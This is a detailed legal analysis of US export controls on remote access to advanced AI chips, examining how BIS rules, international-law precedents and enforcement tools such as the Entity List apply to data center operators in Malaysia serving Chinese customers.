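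This requirement depends on the location, not the customer. Unless an exception applies, a Malaysian bank that wants 64 H200s to detect card fraud needs a license too, and so does the company in Johor when it orders its next 500 chips, even if all its tenants are Malaysian.

BIS exempts chips from the license requirement when they are going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files the required reports. If the Delaware company and the Malaysian company each order 2,000 chips for neighboring buildings, only the Malaysian company has to wait for a license. A Japanese-owned data center there would also need one, although Japan is an ally with strict export controls.

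The security argument for the exemption is that an American parent has assets and executives in the United States, so BIS can punish it more easily if the chips disappear. But where a company has its headquarters is a crude measure of risk, and under BIS's rule a careless American operator gets its chips sooner than a careful Malaysian one. The rule also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, whether or not that was the purpose. The exemption doesn't cover section 744.24.

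The words "transfer within those countries" could also require licenses for small changes in how chips are used. A change of end use counts as a transfer, and the five-country requirement has no minimum like the 12 million TPP in section 744.24. If the Malaysian company stops using 100 chips for its own research and starts renting them to local startups, that looks like a change of end use within Malaysia, so the company may need a license. BIS probably doesn't want thousands of applications like this, and it could use the comment period to say so.

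### A branch, a subsidiary and a reseller

If the data center belongs to a Malaysian branch of the Delaware company, American law covers the operator as well as the chips, because the operator is a US person. Section 744.6 therefore applies whatever chips the operator uses. The 2024 customer-identification rule would also apply if BIS finalized it, and BIS could require the Delaware company to answer survey questions about the site.

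Suppose the Delaware company instead sets up a Malaysian subsidiary that owns the machines and signs the contracts. The subsidiary isn't a US person, so only section 744.6's limits on its American staff and its parent still apply. Yet it counts as American for the five-country exemption, because that test is based on the ultimate parent. American ownership makes it easier for the company to get chips, without subjecting it to most of the duties of an American company. BIS could fix this by making customer checks a condition of the exemption.

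A Malaysian reseller may own no chips at all. If it buys computing from the Delaware company and sells it to the Shanghai developer, BIS's powers depend on where the machines are:

- If they are in Osaka, section 744.24 counts the developer's indirect access, and the Delaware company would generally need a license to devote more than the threshold to it.
- If they are in Virginia, no export control covers an ordinary rental. The 2024 proposal would make the Delaware company ensure that the reseller checks its customers, but it isn't in force.

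In the Osaka case, the reseller can violate ECRA by hiding the developer's name to get around the license requirement, even if it never handles a chip, because ECRA forbids anyone to cause or aid a violation. BIS has a weaker case if the reseller only fails to ask who the developer is.

### An operator with only Chinese chips

A Malaysian company that buys Huawei's Ascend chips to avoid BIS may still fall under BIS's authority, because the foreign direct product rule doesn't depend on the seller's nationality. The chips can be subject to the EAR if a Chinese factory made them with American machines or if Huawei designed them with American software.

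BIS took this position in guidance issued on May 13, 2025, the same day as its policy statement on AI training. The guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips that probably fell under the rule and had probably been made or transferred without a license. The EAR's ban on servicing items involved in a violation also covers buying and using them. On BIS's reading, the Malaysian company could therefore break American law by using a single Ascend server, even if its only customer was a Malaysian school. Section 744.24, by contrast, would not prohibit it from using 700 properly licensed H200s for the Shanghai developer.

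If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought a case, it would have to prove how the chips were made, and Huawei would not help it do so. For chips made in Taiwan and other places outside China, BIS has eased this problem by making manufacturers investigate their customers. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging companies procedures for these investigations. They must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS reduced the ways some designers can overcome that presumption. These measures do not constrain a Chinese factory that has already decided to ignore American rules.

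The guidance can still work as a deterrent. Days after BIS issued it, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Ascend servers, and the minister's office withdrew the announcement the next day, according to Bloomberg.

If Chinese companies ever make advanced chips entirely without American technology, BIS would have no jurisdiction over those chips. It could then only restrict American staff in the cases section 744.6 covers, or blacklist the data center's operator so that it has trouble buying other American products. Blacklisting is a weak threat against an operator that has already replaced those products.

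The table assumes that each operator serves the Shanghai developer from Malaysia, except for the reseller, which uses the Delaware company's machines.

| Operator | Is it a US person? | Does BIS have jurisdiction over the chips? | Does it need a license for more Nvidia chips in Malaysia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned company with H200s | No | Yes, through the direct product rule | Yes |
| Malaysian branch of the Delaware company | Yes | Yes | Only above the section 744.24 threshold, if its supplier reports |
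| Malaysian subsidiary of the Delaware company | No | Yes | Same as the branch |
| Malaysian reseller of the Delaware company's computing | No | Yes, but they belong to its supplier | It buys none |
| Malaysian company with only Ascend chips | No | BIS says probably | Yes, if it wants to switch |

### The Soviet pipeline and the Dutch geophones

Under international law, a state can normally regulate what happens in its territory and what its nationals do abroad. Some states also claim power over foreign conduct that has serious effects at home or threatens their security, but they disagree about how direct the effects must be.

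The Johor rental takes place in Malaysia, and neither the operator nor the customer is American, so BIS has to rely on the rental's effects or on the idea that American jurisdiction follows American technology wherever it goes.

European governments rejected that idea in 1982. After Poland declared martial law, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a gas pipeline to western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American technology licenses. Some of these companies had already signed contracts and received the technology.

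That August, the European Community protested that the measures had no basis in territory or nationality. It argued that the United States couldn't claim power over a foreign company just because the company used American designs, since "goods and technology do not have any nationality". It also objected to Washington encouraging companies to write American export rules into private contracts.

Britain then used a law against foreign trade restrictions to order companies to fulfill their pipeline contracts, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Dallas company, to deliver its compressors. When the subsidiary complied, the Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology. An American court declined to stop the sanction. Reagan lifted the pipeline controls in November 1982, so no court gave a final ruling on them.

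The Dutch case from that September is more useful because a judge examined the legal grounds. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of Geosource in Houston, had agreed to supply a French company with 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect ground vibrations. The goods were for the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver because of the American embargo, and the French company sued in The Hague.

The president of the district court held that Sensor was Dutch because it was incorporated and run in the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States also recognized companies' nationality by place of incorporation. The judge rejected the other possible grounds for American jurisdiction, finding that a foreign policy dispute wasn't the kind of threat to American security that would justify it, and that exporting geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union had no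 direct and unlawful effects in the United States. The court therefore ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones.

*Sensor* is a problem for controls that apply to foreign companies because they are American subsidiaries, which BIS now mostly avoids. Section 744.24 applies to the Delaware company's subsidiary because of its chips, whoever owns it. The ruling is less direct authority on controls based on chips, since the American claim rested on who owned Sensor. The European Community's protest also covered controls based on American technology, so its objections apply closely to the foreign direct product rule.

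BIS has a stronger argument from effects than Reagan had, because the cyberattacks it fears would harm Americans more directly than Soviet income from gas did. That argument would probably satisfy many governments if BIS restricted only computing for the Chinese military, but it is much harder to apply to the Shanghai comic book translator.

American courts would give these objections less weight than a Dutch court would. They try to interpret unclear statutes consistently with international law, a principle from the 1804 *Charming Betsy* case. But ECRA expressly covers reexports by foreign persons, so a challenger could use the principle only to argue for a narrow meaning of "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".

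The Shanghai developer could also sue the Malaysian company for breach of contract, as the French buyer sued Sensor. Malaysian contract law draws heavily on English law, under which a foreign ban usually excuses a company only if it had to perform the contract in the country that imposed the ban. The data center is in Johor, so an American ban might not be a defense by itself. The company's contract should let it stop service if it can't get an American license.

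### Enforcing an American rule in Johor

BIS has no power to search a building in Malaysia, and a Malaysian court would be unlikely to enforce an American fine. BIS can still create other difficulties for the operator without first proving a violation.

The main tool is the Entity List. On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia chips, and six other companies, including Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Exporters now need a license to send them any item subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post, quotes the reason as a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips and notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred.

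Megaspeed has denied the allegations. Alibaba says it will fight the listing and that Apex never diverted restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Like the Chinese textile company in *Changji Esquel*, Alibaba would have to show a clear violation of the statute. A standard based on future risk makes that even harder, because BIS could call the risk significant even if Alibaba proved that every chip was still in its rack.

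A listing doesn't make all business with a company illegal. Under US law, the owner of a building in Johor can generally still rent a room to a listed company, because floor space isn't an item subject to the EAR. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Malaysian government planned to go further and tell data centers not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies. Losing the building may hurt a listed company that already has its chips more than losing the right to buy more.

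The list identifies companies by name, so it is easy to avoid for a while. Until January 10, 2027, BIS has suspended its rule extending listings to majority-owned subsidiaries, so a new subsidiary with a new name isn't automatically covered. BIS listed Megaspeed's subsidiaries separately. It listed the Indonesian one, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia, and Malaysia's trade ministry responded that it had no record of such a company operating there.

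BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying or servicing it. If BIS thinks a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary order, lasting up to 180 days, without hearing from the company first. In April 2018 BIS imposed a seven-year denial order on ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Less than a month later, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the order in July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. A data center wouldn't shut down that fast, because its installed chips would keep working, but it would have growing trouble getting repairs, replacement parts and software updates.

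Suppliers may act before BIS does. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for its sales records, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS listed the company 17 months after Nvidia did. Lenders can be just as important. Even before BIS issued the remote access rule, bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers were on hold.

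The Seagate case shows why suppliers are careful. In April 2023 BIS fined the hard drive maker $300 million for selling about 7.4 million drives, worth more than $1.1 billion, to Huawei without a license between August 2020 and September 2021. Seagate assembled the drives abroad and had maintained that it didn't need a license. BIS said the drives fell under a special direct product rule for Huawei, in force since 2020, because Seagate's factories used laser inspection equipment that was a product of US technology and essential to production.

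BIS penalized Seagate's California company and its Singapore affiliate. They agreed to pay $15 million every three months for five years, accept audits and face a five-year denial order if they broke the agreement. The maximum penalty was around $2.2 billion, twice the value of the sales. Because Seagate settled, no court ruled on BIS's reading of "essential". A Malaysian company with nothing in the United States would have had less reason to settle, though its American suppliers would still want to avoid a similar penalty.

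In the remote access rule, BIS also warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, more license requirements or a lower status under US export controls. BIS can do the last two by itself, but ECRA doesn't give it a general power over imports, so it would need another agency or the President to impose import restrictions.

### When obeying BIS breaks another law

A data center in Frankfurt that wants to keep a large Chinese customer has to apply for an American license, and the application may have to identify the customer's owners. EU data protection law covers people, not companies, so the operator can usually name a Shanghai company and its corporate parent, but it needs a legal ground to send an individual owner's passport details to Washington. The owner's explicit consent could provide that ground for a single application, but would be impractical if BIS later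 demanded the files of every customer. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data isn't enforceable in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, and the operator would need another ground for the transfer.

The EU also has a blocking statute that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. It covers listed laws on Cuba and Iran but not the EAR, so it doesn't stop the Frankfurt operator from complying with section 744.24. German trade rules are a less obvious risk. They forbid German companies to declare that they are taking part in a boycott of another country, and a written promise to a chip seller not to serve any company headquartered in China comes close to such a declaration. A promise to obtain any license that export law requires is safer.

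China's rules address this problem more directly. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 bars anyone from carrying out or helping carry out a foreign country's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organizations, and it lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. Commerce Ministry rules from the same year let the ministry order people in China not to comply with certain foreign laws that block Chinese trade with third countries. After BIS issued its guidance on Ascend chips in May 2025, the ministry warned that anyone who helped carry it out might be breaking the 2021 law.

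The Malaysian company can probably disregard that law if it has no property or staff in China and no plans to do business there. Its position is much worse if it has a Chinese parent or a sister company in Shanghai, because the customer could sue the sister company or ask the government to act against it. If the company writes that it is ending the contract because "US law bans service to Chinese companies", the customer can use the letter as evidence. A letter citing unpaid bills or lack of capacity would not provide that evidence, but giving a false reason creates its own legal risk.

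So far China has responded to the remote access rule with protests and threats. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before a meeting between Xi and Trump, so it may have been partly a bargaining position (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

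Southeast Asian governments have reacted differently from Britain and France in 1982. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia will inform all 117 approved data center projects of the requirements once it has clarified them with Washington. Johari also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants illegally reexporting chips and that "we cannot simply accuse". Singapore has been less receptive. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that Singapore assists American checks and investigates breaches of its own laws, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026).

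Malaysia has a lot to lose whether it complies with American controls or resists them. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that some of the projects depend on Chinese demand. Malaysia can hardly run the others without American-designed chips. When the Malaysian government tells its companies to comply, the objection that BIS is intruding on Malaysian territory loses much of its practical force, because the government best placed to raise it has chosen not to.

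A week before the remote access rule took effect, Johari said Malaysia was considering its own law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could require the company in Johor to identify its customers even if it used only Chinese chips with no American technology. Malaysia could enforce the law by inspecting the building and collecting fines through its courts.
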